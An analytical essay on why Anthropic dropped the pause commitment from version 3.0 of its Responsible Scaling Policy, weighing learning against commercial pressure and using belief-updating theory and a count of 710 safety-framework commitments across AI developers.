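In the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the required safety procedures. Version 3.0 no longer contains that commitment. Karnofsky called the removal the biggest change, although Anthropic did not use the word "pause" in its own post.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it recommends to the whole industry. It still commits on its own to the ASL-3 safeguards for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. But protection against theft by state-level attackers, which version 2.2 required at the highest AI research threshold, is now only a recommendation to the industry. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower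 if rivals didn't match them, and now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Two new kinds of document partly replace the promise. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments, such as research projects aimed at unprecedented levels of security. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff use, and explains why it decided to go ahead. GovAI's analysts value these reports but note that they broadly match existing expectations under California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, so the reports are weak evidence of what Anthropic would have done voluntarily.

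Anthropic gave up a promise about future models without lowering any safeguard already in place. Both explanations, learning and commercial pressure, therefore have to account for a decision about future drawbacks and benefits.

### What Anthropic said it had learned

Anthropic's argument starts from its 2023 plan. The company hoped that when a model reached a threshold, it would have evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act, and that governments would be helping by the time models needed safeguards too demanding for one company. Anthropic gave four reasons why this had not worked.

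Anthropic's first reason for the revision is that the thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can't make a strong case that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes a similar view from Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Painter took the revision as further evidence that society was unprepared, because methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with capabilities.

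The ambiguity is probably real, but it alone doesn't explain why Anthropic had to drop the promise. The old policy already had a rule for uncertain cases, the burden of proof that led Anthropic to apply ASL-3 in May 2025. The ambiguity mainly hurt the plan to persuade others, since a developer that isn't sure its model is dangerous will struggle to convince a government. At the next threshold, the same rule could require a pause over a danger that nobody could demonstrate. How reasonable that seems depends heavily on what the pause would cost, so under the pressure account, we would also expect a company to become less tolerant of ambiguity when caution becomes expensive.

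Anthropic's second reason is an extensive wet-lab trial it supported, in which people did real laboratory work. The results remained ambiguous. One difficulty was that more powerful models are available by the time such a long study ends. Karnofsky, apparently writing about the same study, described a well-resourced randomised trial whose results had not yet been published. He said that nine months after Anthropic became unable to argue that the risk was low, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

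Others can check this claim once the results are published. But the trial concerned the danger that the ASL-3 safeguards address, and Anthropic kept those safeguards. The trial is relevant to the abandoned promise only by analogy, because it suggests that the next threshold may be just as hard to judge. An inconclusive result also fits both explanations about equally well. A clear demonstration of danger would have been more revealing, because Anthropic would have had the evidence its 2023 plan called for and would have had to decide whether to act on it.

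The third reason is that governments moved slowly. Anthropic counts some successes, including laws in California and New York that require safety frameworks, but says American federal policy has shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Outsiders can easily confirm much of this. But the lack of regulation, like a rival's launch, is a common cause because it makes a pause both less useful and more expensive.

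The two explanations do differ about what Anthropic should have done next. If it thought that only collective action could keep the risk low, it had a strong reason to campaign for rules that would bind every developer, including itself. GovAI's analysts judged in early 2026 that it was doing less than its own reasoning called for, though they allowed for the difficult political climate. A commenter quoted by thezvi went further, arguing that political will depends partly on what leading developers say, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly disparaged the idea of a pause. Defenders reply that publishing risk assessments and industry-wide recommendations can build support for regulation. A company may also achieve more with a reluctant government by making modest requests. The gap between Anthropic's argument and its campaigning is therefore only mild evidence of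 commercial pressure.

Finally, Anthropic said that no company could reach the highest levels of security alone. It cited the American research organisation RAND, which says in a report that its top security level, SL5, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. The report supports Anthropic's claim about SL5, but the old policy didn't clearly require SL5. Version 2.2 required at least the ASL-4 security standard at the AI R&D-5 threshold, where a model could dramatically speed up AI progress, though Anthropic had added that it might need something stronger. GovAI equates the ASL-4 standard with SL4, one level below SL5.

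RAND's report also can't have changed the company's mind. It dates from 2024, and Anthropic cited it in version 2.2 of its policy, in May 2025, while describing its required safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Anthropic later said it had recognised from the beginning that some of the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company, which is hard to reconcile with that description.

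Something else must have made them look less achievable between May 2025 and February 2026. Two possible causes are the company's experience of building ASL-3 security and its forecast of when it would need the next level. Karnofsky said that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of models crossing the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from states in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Evidence can lead a company to shorten its forecast, but a shorter forecast also means that it would have to accept such a pause or restrictions sooner to keep its promise.

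### Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky's emphasis differed from the company's. He said the revision was mainly a correction of design flaws. He didn't think current systems posed a high catastrophic risk. He also denied that a recent realisation about regulation had prompted the change, because he considered the poor prospects for regulation already well known.

He doesn't necessarily contradict the company, since a government's inaction can be a condition for a revision without triggering it. But his account makes the third premise less useful for explaining why Anthropic acted when it did.

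Karnofsky thinks the main flaw was how Anthropic set its targets. It required whatever would keep the risk low, without asking whether its staff could do it. This worked for the ASL-3 rules against misuse. The target of stopping jailbreaks was ambitious but achievable, and he thinks the policy got many departments to cooperate on something they would otherwise have neglected. It worked less well for security, where employees disagreed about whether the standard covered sophisticated colleagues with authorised access to the weights. Karnofsky thought protecting against them would have been unrealistic in the time available, which gives some support to the suspicion that the launch schedule influenced the May 2025 footnote.

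He saw no achievable target for ASL-4. Staff could gamble on projects that might produce very strong protection but would more likely waste effort, or they could improve security gradually and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon. He also worried that the focus on weight theft had drawn people away from many smaller, less glamorous security improvements.

Much of this counts as learning. Anthropic found out how its rules worked when people tried to follow them, and an outsider with no stake in the company might also prefer goals that staff can reach. But a goal can be unreachable either because nobody knows how to achieve it or because achieving it would require slowing down. Karnofsky openly said that pausing was one way to meet the ASL-4 requirement, but he rejected it because he thought a unilateral pause would be bad on the merits. Calling the targets unachievable therefore partly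 depends on having already decided against a pause.

He also says openly that he wants the most risk reduction for each unit of burden on the business. He argues that extreme demands make companies uncompetitive, provoke a backlash and encourage people to follow only the letter of a rule. Someone who cares only about safety could accept that argument, but it makes his recommendation depend partly on the burden to the business. If that burden rose, his recommendation could change even if he had learned nothing new about the danger.

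The dates help a little in telling the two readings apart. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change the following month. Drake Thomas, another employee, said that staff were discussing something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, and that many could read near-final drafts for at least three months before publication.

The idea is therefore older than some of the events that both sides use to explain it. ASL-3 was activated in May 2025, so neither the experience of running those safeguards nor the nine months without compelling evidence can have started the process. The commercial news of February 2026 can't have started it either. Later events may still have persuaded the board, which according to thezvi approved the changes only shortly before publication. But the long draft history makes the month of release weaker evidence of why the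 policy changed.

### The case for commercial pressure

Anthropic openly cited competition as a reason for the revision. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training models. Futurism reported that he also said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In other remarks that thezvi quotes, Kaplan said Anthropic would probably "lose relevance as an innovator" if it withdrew while others continued. He denied that the revision was a U-turn.

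Critics can read these remarks as an admission of commercial pressure, but "relevance" might mean influence over safety as well as market share. The argument from influence is the hardest to classify as either learning or commercial pressure. Anthropic answers one question this argument raises by naming safeguards it will keep whatever its rivals do. The answer is less impressive than it could be because those safeguards were already running, at what the company called reasonable cost. GovAI's analysts add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even these commitments.

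A pause would have been expensive for Anthropic. The company had released Claude Opus 4.6 that month, and thezvi wrote in April that this model and Claude Code, the company's programming tool, were "very clearly the frontier". Customers pay a developer in that position for its lead, which shrinks every month that the developer pauses. Karnofsky himself expected a unilateral pause to make Anthropic look alarmist and to help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. Many of the people deciding also had money at stake. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, described the senior employees who had defended the policy as "at least deca-millionaires".

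The lead also weakens one of the safety arguments. Kaplan described a situation in which Anthropic adds no risk because others are going ahead anyway. That is plausible if Anthropic follows its rivals across a threshold, but if it is in front, it may cross first, and then the added risk isn't small. As thezvi points out, the old clause about rivals applied when another developer had passed a threshold or was about to, whereas the new policy allows Anthropic to cross one first.

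In 2023, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training, and said its partners would keep access to existing models in the meantime. If it kept this promise, a pause would have hurt it less than the critics suppose. If it didn't, it let the cost of meeting its commitment rise and then decided that the cost was too high. The size of the reserves Anthropic held for this purpose would be better evidence of financial pressure than any of its statements about competitors.

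Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher, thought it plausible, though he couldn't confirm it, that Anthropic had used its commitments to attract investors who cared about safety. Thomas declined to comment on fundraising. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, commercial interest would help explain why Anthropic made the promise as well as why it withdrew it.

Anthropic's confrontation with the US Department of War in the same period is some evidence against the commercial pressure account. Thezvi credits the company with standing up for what it believed in, even if its choices were unwise. A company that gave way whenever a principle became expensive would probably have behaved differently. But a company can hold firm on one issue because it is giving way on another, and a quarrel with a powerful customer can make it more anxious to keep the rest of its business growing. The episode therefore counts against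 little more than the crudest version of the pressure account.

Critics mainly emphasize that Anthropic dropped the promise before it had ever stopped the company from doing anything. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had predicted a substantial chance that the policy would at some point force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April it stood at about 0%. Anthropic said that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, saw this as the usual pattern in which companies promise an expensive precaution for later and abandon it when the time comes to take it.

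Some critics had expected this, which counts in their favour. Habryka called the old policy obviously unworkable for a company with Anthropic's aims. If outsiders could see that in 2023, the company was either slow to learn it or had little reason to look until keeping the promise threatened to hurt it. But Karnofsky also doubts that any frontier company would pause significantly on its own because of such a policy, so his view predicts the same outcome.

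The timing fits both explanations. A company that concludes a promise was a mistake should say so early, and even thezvi prefers an open retreat to a quiet one just before a launch. But a company that expects to break a promise also benefits from withdrawing it before anyone can point to the dangerous model the promise was supposed to stop.

The timing of Anthropic's revision is a puzzle for the pressure account. If the promise had caused no trouble in the meantime, a purely commercial company should have kept it for as long as possible and enjoyed the goodwill. Anthropic gave up that goodwill early, perhaps because the promise was already causing trouble. Karnofsky says it was and specifies where.

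### The pressure on risk assessment

Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to slow down or stop unilaterally if it had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5. Karnofsky thought this would be extremely damaging to the company and do the public little good. He says he felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track, but he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements. GovAI's analysts treat the same incentive as one of the company's two main justifications for the revision.

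This testimony is valuable because it was awkward to give. An assessor who admits to such pressure invites people to doubt every earlier statement that a model was below a threshold, so the admission makes it more likely that Karnofsky really felt the pressure. But it also provides a convenient argument for removing an expensive rule, which is a reason to look carefully at the conclusion he draws from it.

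His account supports both explanations, at different points. Anthropic learned that a rule meant to make its assessments matter could also make them less accurate. This counts as learning because it is knowledge about how well the company's tests measure danger. But Anthropic also learned that commercial stakes were affecting how it judged the evidence, which is the arrow from stakes to evidence in the diagram of the two paths. He was in a position to feel that pressure himself.

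Anthropic responded to this problem by removing the penalty. An outsider who wanted only to prevent harm would certainly want to fix the problem too, but could leave the pause in place and give the decision about thresholds to people who wouldn't bear the loss. The outsider could also replace the sudden halt with a series of smaller restrictions, so that no single judgement would lead to such a large loss.

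Karnofsky sees several problems with using independent judges. Reviewers would see very sensitive information and could damage the company unfairly, few people have experience with such reviews, and many of those qualified have ties to Anthropic's staff or might receive donations from them. These difficulties are real, and Version 3.0 therefore requires an outside review only for extremely capable models, and only if Anthropic has heavily redacted the report. Karnofsky said that the threshold should ideally be somewhat lower, but that the company ran short of time to refine it. A shortage of suitable reviewers is a reason to delay the transfer of authority, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had to drop the pause commitment before making that transfer.

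Removing the penalty also does not remove the pressure entirely. A Risk Report that called the danger unacceptable would still worry customers and regulators, so the company would have a reason to avoid writing one. If it wanted to go ahead by arguing that its own model added little to the existing risk, it would gain from making that addition look small. Version 3.0 requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve such a report, but both are the company's own governing bodies.

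The pressure is probably weaker than before, as Karnofsky claims, because an alarming conclusion no longer stops the business, but this also means the conclusion has less effect. GovAI's analysts expect that a company would provoke less reaction by admitting to unacceptable risk in a report while defending a release than by breaking a promise to pause.

If the prospect of a pause put pressure on the people who judged models, it presumably also put pressure on the people who judged the policy. They had to decide whether the thresholds were badly designed, whether the safeguards were achievable and whether a pause would do any good, and each of these judgements left plenty of room for motivated reasoning. Karnofsky offers no reason to think that they were better protected from that pressure than the judgements about models. He may have been right about all of them, but his testimony makes it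 harder to treat Anthropic's reading of its own evidence as independent of its interests.

### Whether the promise had always been conditional

Some of Anthropic's defenders think there was less to explain than the critics believe, because the promise had never been unconditional. Their best evidence is METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which appeared a week after Anthropic's first policy. METR, then called ARC Evals, had advised the company on that policy, and Karnofsky had helped word METR's proposal.

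METR worried that careful developers might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, so it suggested an escape clause. A developer could continue scaling if it believed that the risk from others was unacceptably high and had exhausted the other ways of preventing it, including intensive campaigning for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was using the clause and that its scaling was "no longer safe". It would also have to keep working with governments on limits that applied to everyone, including itself. In the same document, METR suggested that a policy might commit a developer to pause indefinitely if a model had extreme capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction.

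Version 3.0 doesn't follow that procedure. Anthropic has not declared that its scaling is unsafe. Karnofsky now thinks the clause relied too much on capability tests, because a company may have to act long before it can prove the danger is real. If Anthropic had kept the old policy and waited to use its exit clause, he says, nobody would have been alarmed, and other developers would have learned they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. In the meantime, staff would have had to follow two incompatible plans.

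Anthropic's first policy had a narrower exception than METR's. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions in "a situation of extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case in public as far as possible. But in ordinary competition, according to a footnote, Anthropic would ignore other companies' language models when it measured the risk from its own. This was meant to avoid a race to the bottom, since the fact that other models posed a risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The second version of the policy added the broader clause about rivals.

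Other statements from Anthropic and its employees also sounded firm. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, described the policy as a set of protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting" and called the commitment to pause perhaps its most notable aspect. When someone complained in an online discussion that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Hubinger replied that they were "very clear" and pointed to the sentence in bold type. Habryka says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, and that some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't secure the models against state-backed hackers.

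Anthropic's staff have since conceded part of this. Hubinger maintains he meant only that the policy stated its lines clearly, not that the company would never move them. Thomas said that many employees, himself included, had presented the commitments as more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgement. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. He also points out that his own earlier writing on such commitments discussed escape clauses, and Thomas and Habryka agree that he personally had been consistent.

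The policy texts support the critics more than the defenders. Anthropic always reserved the right to amend the policy and always allowed for an emergency, but neither provision makes a promise depend on whether ordinary competitors adopt the same rules. Anthropic could have included that condition in the first version, but it wrote nearly the opposite. The defenders are right that the promise already depended on rivals in principle by the time Anthropic dropped it, but this shows that the company had been moving away from its original position for some time.

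The dispute matters because it determines how large a change there is to explain. If the promise had depended on rivals from the start, it would already have covered their failure to follow, and version 3.0 would mostly have clarified the wording. But the promise did not depend on rivals, so Anthropic reversed its view of an argument it had already considered in 2023. It may have done so because it had expected other companies and governments to follow its lead, and they had not. Or it may have rejected the argument in 2023 because doing so placed little burden on the company while no model was near the higher thresholds, and accepted it once a model was getting close.

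### What the case can settle

The public record makes it hard to deny that commercial considerations played a part in the revision, or that Anthropic had learned something. Kaplan cited competitors, and Karnofsky weighed the pain to the business and said the company's interests put pressure on its assessments. These statements are direct evidence that commercial stakes entered the reasoning, which is stronger than the usual inference from timing. As for learning, outsiders can confirm that governments moved slowly and have some independent support for the claim that the tests are inconclusive. People inside the company were also making the argument about design flaws a year before it published the revision.

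Nobody can tell from this record whether either cause would have been enough without the other. One would need to know what Anthropic would have done if it had reached the same view of thresholds, rivals and governments but had very little to lose from a long pause. Some of Karnofsky's objections don't depend on how much Anthropic would lose. He thought a unilateral slowdown would probably be counterproductive, because others would see it as crying wolf. This suggests he might have opposed the commitment even if Anthropic had little to lose from a pause, but he doesn't discuss that case. The board also had to approve the revision, and its members may have had other reasons.

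The revision was not necessarily wrong, even if pressure contributed to it. Habryka thinks Anthropic broke a promise but was right to abandon the policy. GovAI's analysts were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive, because they preferred an honest policy to a promise they already doubted the company would keep.

Thezvi has promised to say publicly that he was wrong about Anthropic if the company ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost. Such a pause would be more informative now than before February 2026, because Anthropic would be accepting the cost without having promised to. Under the old policy, it might have paused only to avoid being caught breaking its word.

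## What the direction of revisions can show

A series of revisions might reveal more about a company's reasons than a single revision, such as Anthropic's version 3.0. If a company repeatedly says it is revising its commitments because of what it has learned, and each revision makes them easier to meet, outsiders have some reason to doubt that learning alone explains the changes. This argument has a mathematical basis, which also shows where it fails.

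### Why an unbiased learner can't expect to change in one direction

Someone who expects tomorrow's evidence to lower their estimate of a danger should lower the estimate today. For someone who learns without bias, today's estimate therefore equals the expected value of tomorrow's, which is the average of the possible estimates weighted by their probabilities.

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) turned this property into statistical tests of how people change their minds. An earlier draft of the paper illustrates the property with two tosses of a fair coin. Before the first toss, an observer gives a 25% chance to two heads. Heads on the first toss raises this to 50%, and tails lowers it to 0%. The two results are equally likely, so the average is still 25%. If the first toss was heads, the second moves the belief from 50% to either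 100% or 0%, and the average is still 50%.

The same idea applies to forecasts. If forecasters use everything they know, their latest revision should not help anyone predict the next. Nordhaus tested this in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987) on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. He found a positive correlation between successive revisions in 50 of 51 tests, so a forecaster who had just raised a figure tended to raise it again.

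By this argument, nobody should be able to predict how a company will next revise its safety framework just by asking what would suit its business. If people can do so repeatedly, something other than unbiased learning is probably contributing to the revisions. The same applies when alarming findings are the profitable ones.

### Many small steps and a rare large one

The property concerns the average change, so upward and downward changes don't have to be equally common. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) calls it a common misconception that the direction of a change of mind should never be predictable.

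Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40% chance that its model can help amateurs make a weapon. It has a test that detects this ability half the time and never gives a false alarm. There is a 20% chance of an alarm, which would raise the developer's estimate to 100%, and an 80% chance of a clean result, which would lower it to 25%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their chances, is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 25% = 40%, which matches the original estimate, as it should.

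After a clean result, the developer repeats the test under the same conditions. There is now a 12.5% chance of an alarm and an 87.5% chance of a second clean result, which would lower the belief from 25% to about 14%. The expected belief is still 25%. But before either test, the chance that both come back clean is 0.8 × 0.875, or 70%, so the developer can predict that it will probably become less worried twice in a row, even though it learns without bias. If it relaxed its policy a little each time, outsiders would see two revisions, both convenient for the developer.

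In this example, the rare move upward is much larger than the common moves downward. Augenblick and Rabin's draft describes a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without a gaffe makes his victory slightly more likely, so an unbiased observer may raise their estimate every day until the election. A developer worried about a disaster is in a similar position each month the disaster doesn't happen.

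Their test adds up the squares of all the changes in a belief. For an unbiased learner who starts at 50% and eventually finds out the truth, this total averages 0.25 and has less than a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07. The test can therefore detect beliefs that swing back and forth too much, but not a slow drift in a single series, because the squares of small changes are tiny.

Large predictable changes are harder to excuse. Carlsmith points out that people should never think it more than 50% likely that their belief in something will later double. The same reasoning limits how far a confident developer can expect to relax. If it is 90% sure that a safeguard is necessary, it should give at most an 18% chance to ever being only 45% sure. (Its doubt would have to grow from 10% to 55%, and 10/55 is about 18%.)

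Outsiders could apply such limits only if they knew how large each change was, and the strictness of a policy has no natural scale like the 0% to 100% used for beliefs. Augenblick and Rabin show that without some way to judge the scale of the changes, nobody can call any series of them too improbable for an unbiased learner.

### Forecasters who are slow to change their minds

Most of the forecasters Nordhaus studied were not deciding whether to release a product, so their runs of revisions probably had causes other than pressure to release one. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, concluded that forecasters absorb news slowly. Forecasters may also have disliked large, sudden changes, which can look inconsistent. Fuhrer (2019), in *Intrinsic Expectations Persistence*, found that professional forecasters and households under-react to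 new information and stay too close to their earlier forecasts.

If a company's staff learned one year that a safeguard was nearly useless, they might relax it a little in each of the next three versions of the policy, because small steps are easier to defend than a sudden reversal. Outsiders could then predict the second and third revisions from the first.

But slow learning can push revisions in either direction, depending on the evidence. A company that was slow to absorb alarming results would tighten its policy repeatedly. Slow learning can therefore explain why successive revisions go in the same direction, but not why they favour the company, unless the evidence did too.

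People can also err by changing their minds too much. Augenblick and Rabin examined predictions of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 forecasters and found that their beliefs moved about 20% more than what they learned could justify. A company could therefore fail a test of unbiased learning for reasons unrelated to money.

### Zhu's count of 710 commitments

The SaferAI researchers found that commitments weakened in the two frameworks that changed during their scoring. In *Silent Revision*, a September study from the Oxford Internet Institute, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers.

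The study tracks individual commitments. A commitment is any statement, firm or weak, in which a company commits itself to a practice. The coders looked for each commitment in the next version of the policy and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. A relocated commitment appears only in a separate document or among non-binding recommendations. The coders also recorded new commitments.

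A change counted as material if it affected the commitment's scope, its trigger, who has to act, how firm the obligation is, how much the company discloses, or what happens after a given result. If a commitment became stricter in some respects and looser in others, the rule was to count it as weakened.

This produced 710 entries. A Claude model assisted with the first round of coding. Zhu checked 244 entries individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot-check of 45 led to one correction. The model then coded all the entries three more times without seeing the earlier codes. Zhu re-examined the 249 entries where any of these runs differed from the existing code, had fresh copies of the model code them again, and made 37 more changes.

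In total, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments, of which 230, or 75%, were weakenings, counting removals and relocations. Nine of the twelve pairs had a majority of weakenings:

| Revision | Changes to existing commitments | Share that were weakenings | Commitments added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 57 | 82% | 22 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 60 | 93% | 26 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 32 | 94% | 10 |
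| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 23 | 74% | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 16 | 38% | 11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 24 | 46% | 57 |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 13 | 69% | 8 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 15 | 73% | 9 |
| xAI, drafts of 10 and 20 February 2025 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 27 | 63% | 7 |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 4 | 25% | 5 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 34 | 71% | 10 |

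The overall share doesn't depend on any one company. It stays between 67% (without Anthropic) and 78% when each developer is left out in turn. It is 70% without the 54 changes that went both ways, and still 75% without the eight relocations. The share was 78% for versions published before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 72% for later versions.

The main weakness is that no human coded the commitments independently of Zhu, who also designed the rules and settled the disputes. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries and agreed closely on which changes were material and on their direction. The share of weakenings in the sample was 78% and 77% under their codes and 85% under Zhu's. This shows that different models can apply the rules in much the same way, but they might all make the same mistake.

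Anthropic also makes the models that helped to code its policies, which is awkward. This did not obviously help the company, since its two revisions had some of the highest shares of weakenings. Zhu has published the coding sheet and a package for human coders, so others can check the coding.

### How much weight the 75% can bear

If the 306 changes were independent and each was equally likely to go either way, 230 weakenings would be practically impossible. But a company can change dozens of commitments through a single decision. Anthropic, for example, affected many commitments at once when it separated its own plans from its recommendations to the industry. The number of independent observations is therefore much closer to the number of revisions than to 306.

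A sign test treats each revision as one observation. If weakenings were as likely as not to form the majority in any given pair, the chance of nine or more such majorities in twelve would be 299/4,096, or about 0.07. That is suggestive, but it misses the usual cutoff of 0.05. (This is the one-sided probability, which ignores equally lopsided results in the other direction.)

The result is also sensitive to what is counted. One of the nine majorities consists of a single change between two xAI drafts published ten days apart. Without that pair, the count is eight of eleven and the probability rises to about 0.11. Also dropping xAI's December 2025 revision, which changed only four existing commitments, leaves eight of ten and lowers the probability to about 0.05. Counting companies instead of revisions gives six of seven with a majority of weakenings, and a probability of about 0.06. None of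 these figures accounts for the companies having faced many of the same events.

The twelve pairs are also only part of the record, because the study's main count leaves out seven of the 19 version-labeled revisions the seven companies had made. Five of the seven omitted revisions are Anthropic revisions for which the company published a marked-up copy showing every edit, including the footnote change of May 2025. Zhu separately traced one of the five, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found four weakened commitments and one added commitment among 61.

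Another problem is that the 75% leaves out the 173 new commitments. If they are included, weakenings make up 48% of all material changes. A defender of the companies could therefore say that they tightened their policies slightly more often than they loosened them.

Counting every addition as a tightening would also be misleading. A company may replace a firm promise with two softer ones, which would count as one weakening and up to two additions. Anthropic's version 3.0 removed the old pause commitment and introduced regular Risk Reports, and few people would say the reports made up for the lost commitment just because each counts as one change. An added sentence may also say only that the company "may" do something, repeat what a law already requires, or describe what staff already did.

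Meta accounts for 57 of the additions, and without its revision, weakenings would be 55% of all material changes. The Naver figure is unreliable because only an English summary of its 2024 framework is public, so some of its nine additions may have already been in the full 2024 text. Whether weakenings are a majority therefore depends on Meta's revision and on how one counts new sentences.

The coding also makes it easier for existing commitments to count as weakened than as strengthened. A commitment worded as "we will" is already at the top of the scale for firmness, so its firmness can only stay the same or fall. The company can still widen the commitment's scope or lower its threshold, but companies that want to do more often write a new commitment, which the 75% excludes. Even a company that tightened and loosened its policy equally might therefore show mostly weakenings among its old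 commitments.

The counts also leave out the size of each change. Microsoft used to promise a discussion of possible improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises one at least every twelve. That counts as one weakening, and so does Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause training until its security was good enough. As the weapons test example shows, unbiased learning can produce many small changes in one direction if the rarer changes in the other are large enough, and a count can't show whether they were.

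Finally, weakening a commitment isn't necessarily good for business. Microsoft presumably gains very little by holding one fewer meeting a year, while tightening a commitment may be worth a lot if it reassures large customers. To test the argument properly, someone would have to judge which direction suited the company for each commitment, preferably before seeing how it had changed. Zhu coded only how the commitments changed.

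### Policies are not beliefs

Even if the count were perfect, the whole argument faces a strong objection. The mathematical property applies to beliefs, but a safety framework is a decision about what to do, so a company can hold unbiased beliefs and still expect to loosen its policy.

Suppose a developer knows that models become dangerous at a score of 40, 60 or 80 on some test, and considers each equally likely. To be safe, it requires stronger safeguards from a score of 40. Later research reveals the true figure. If it is 40, the developer keeps the threshold where it is. Otherwise, it raises the threshold to 60 or 80. The developer's best estimate was 60 before the research and will on average still be 60 after it, so its beliefs are unbiased. But its threshold will rise by an average of 20 points and can never fall.

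This is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty when a mistake could be catastrophic. Outsiders would see only loosening, even from a company with no commercial interest.

The objection holds only where uncertainty has fallen. A developer that starts strict because it doesn't know where the danger begins has no reason to relax while it still doesn't know. The objection is therefore a poor defence of version 3.0, because Anthropic said its thresholds had turned out more ambiguous than expected. It is a better defence of dropping a safeguard that trials have shown to be redundant.

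A first draft may also promise too much because the company has not yet tried to build the safeguards. Anthropic gave a version of this reason when it said it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments". Staff also tend to discover excessive promises first, because they notice a rule that demands too much as soon as they try to follow it but may not notice one that demands too little until something goes wrong. An organization without a commercial motive, such as a charity, would have the same problem if it wrote safety rules.

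But a company that learned without bias would correct for this. After finding its promises too ambitious, it should write more modest ones the next time, so later revisions should be more balanced. The figures are mixed. At Google DeepMind, the share of weakenings fell from 74% to 38% from one revision to the next. At Anthropic it rose from 82% to 93%, though many of the commitments dropped in version 3.0 concerned future models, so the company had had less chance to learn that they were unrealistic. Two traced revisions per company are not much evidence.

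A written forecast would help outsiders distinguish the planned loosening of a deliberately strict policy from a retreat. In the first version of its framework, a company could say that it had set a threshold low because it was uncertain about a specific question, and that it expected to raise the threshold if a given trial produced a given result. If it raised the threshold after that result, outsiders would have good reason to believe the explanation. Calling the framework a living document, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, doesn't help with this, because readers learn only that the text will change and not in which direction.

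Such a forecast would be informative partly because a company that mainly wanted goodwill would probably leave it out. Customers, staff and regulators will be less impressed by a promise if the company says at the outset that it expects to weaken it. The forecast would also need to name results that would lead the company to keep or lower the threshold, since otherwise the company could use it to justify any later weakening.

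Without forecasts, the direction of revisions is modest evidence against the view that learning explains everything. Suppose an observer thinks a record like the one Zhu found had a probability of 0.85 if commercial pressure contributed to the revisions, and 0.6 if only learning drove them. The second figure is fairly high because the observer assumes that companies started strict and that their drafts promised too much. The likelihood ratio is about 0.7, which would lower the probability of pure learning from 50% to about 41%. These numbers are guesses, but a much lower ratio would be hard to justify, because ordinary caution can also produce a series of loosening revisions.

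### Whether quiet loosening reveals a motive

For each change in the eight pairs where the company had published some account of the revision, Zhu also recorded whether someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed in that direction. For 252 of 392 material changes, or 64%, they would not. This share ranged from 48% for Google DeepMind's version 3.1 to 86% for Microsoft's revision. xAI had published no accounts of its revisions.

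In 134 of those 252 cases, the account mentioned the commitment or its general class but left out the direction or substance of the change. Under a more lenient standard that counts these cases as identified, the share of changes that readers would miss falls from 64% to 30%. Grouping the changes by section of the document also lowers the share, to 49% under the strict standard and 20% under the lenient one.

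Longer accounts weren't clearly better. Readers would miss 70% of the changes where the company wrote a narrative and 61% where it listed items. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). The number of listed items seemed to matter more than the number of words, but eight revisions are too few to be sure.

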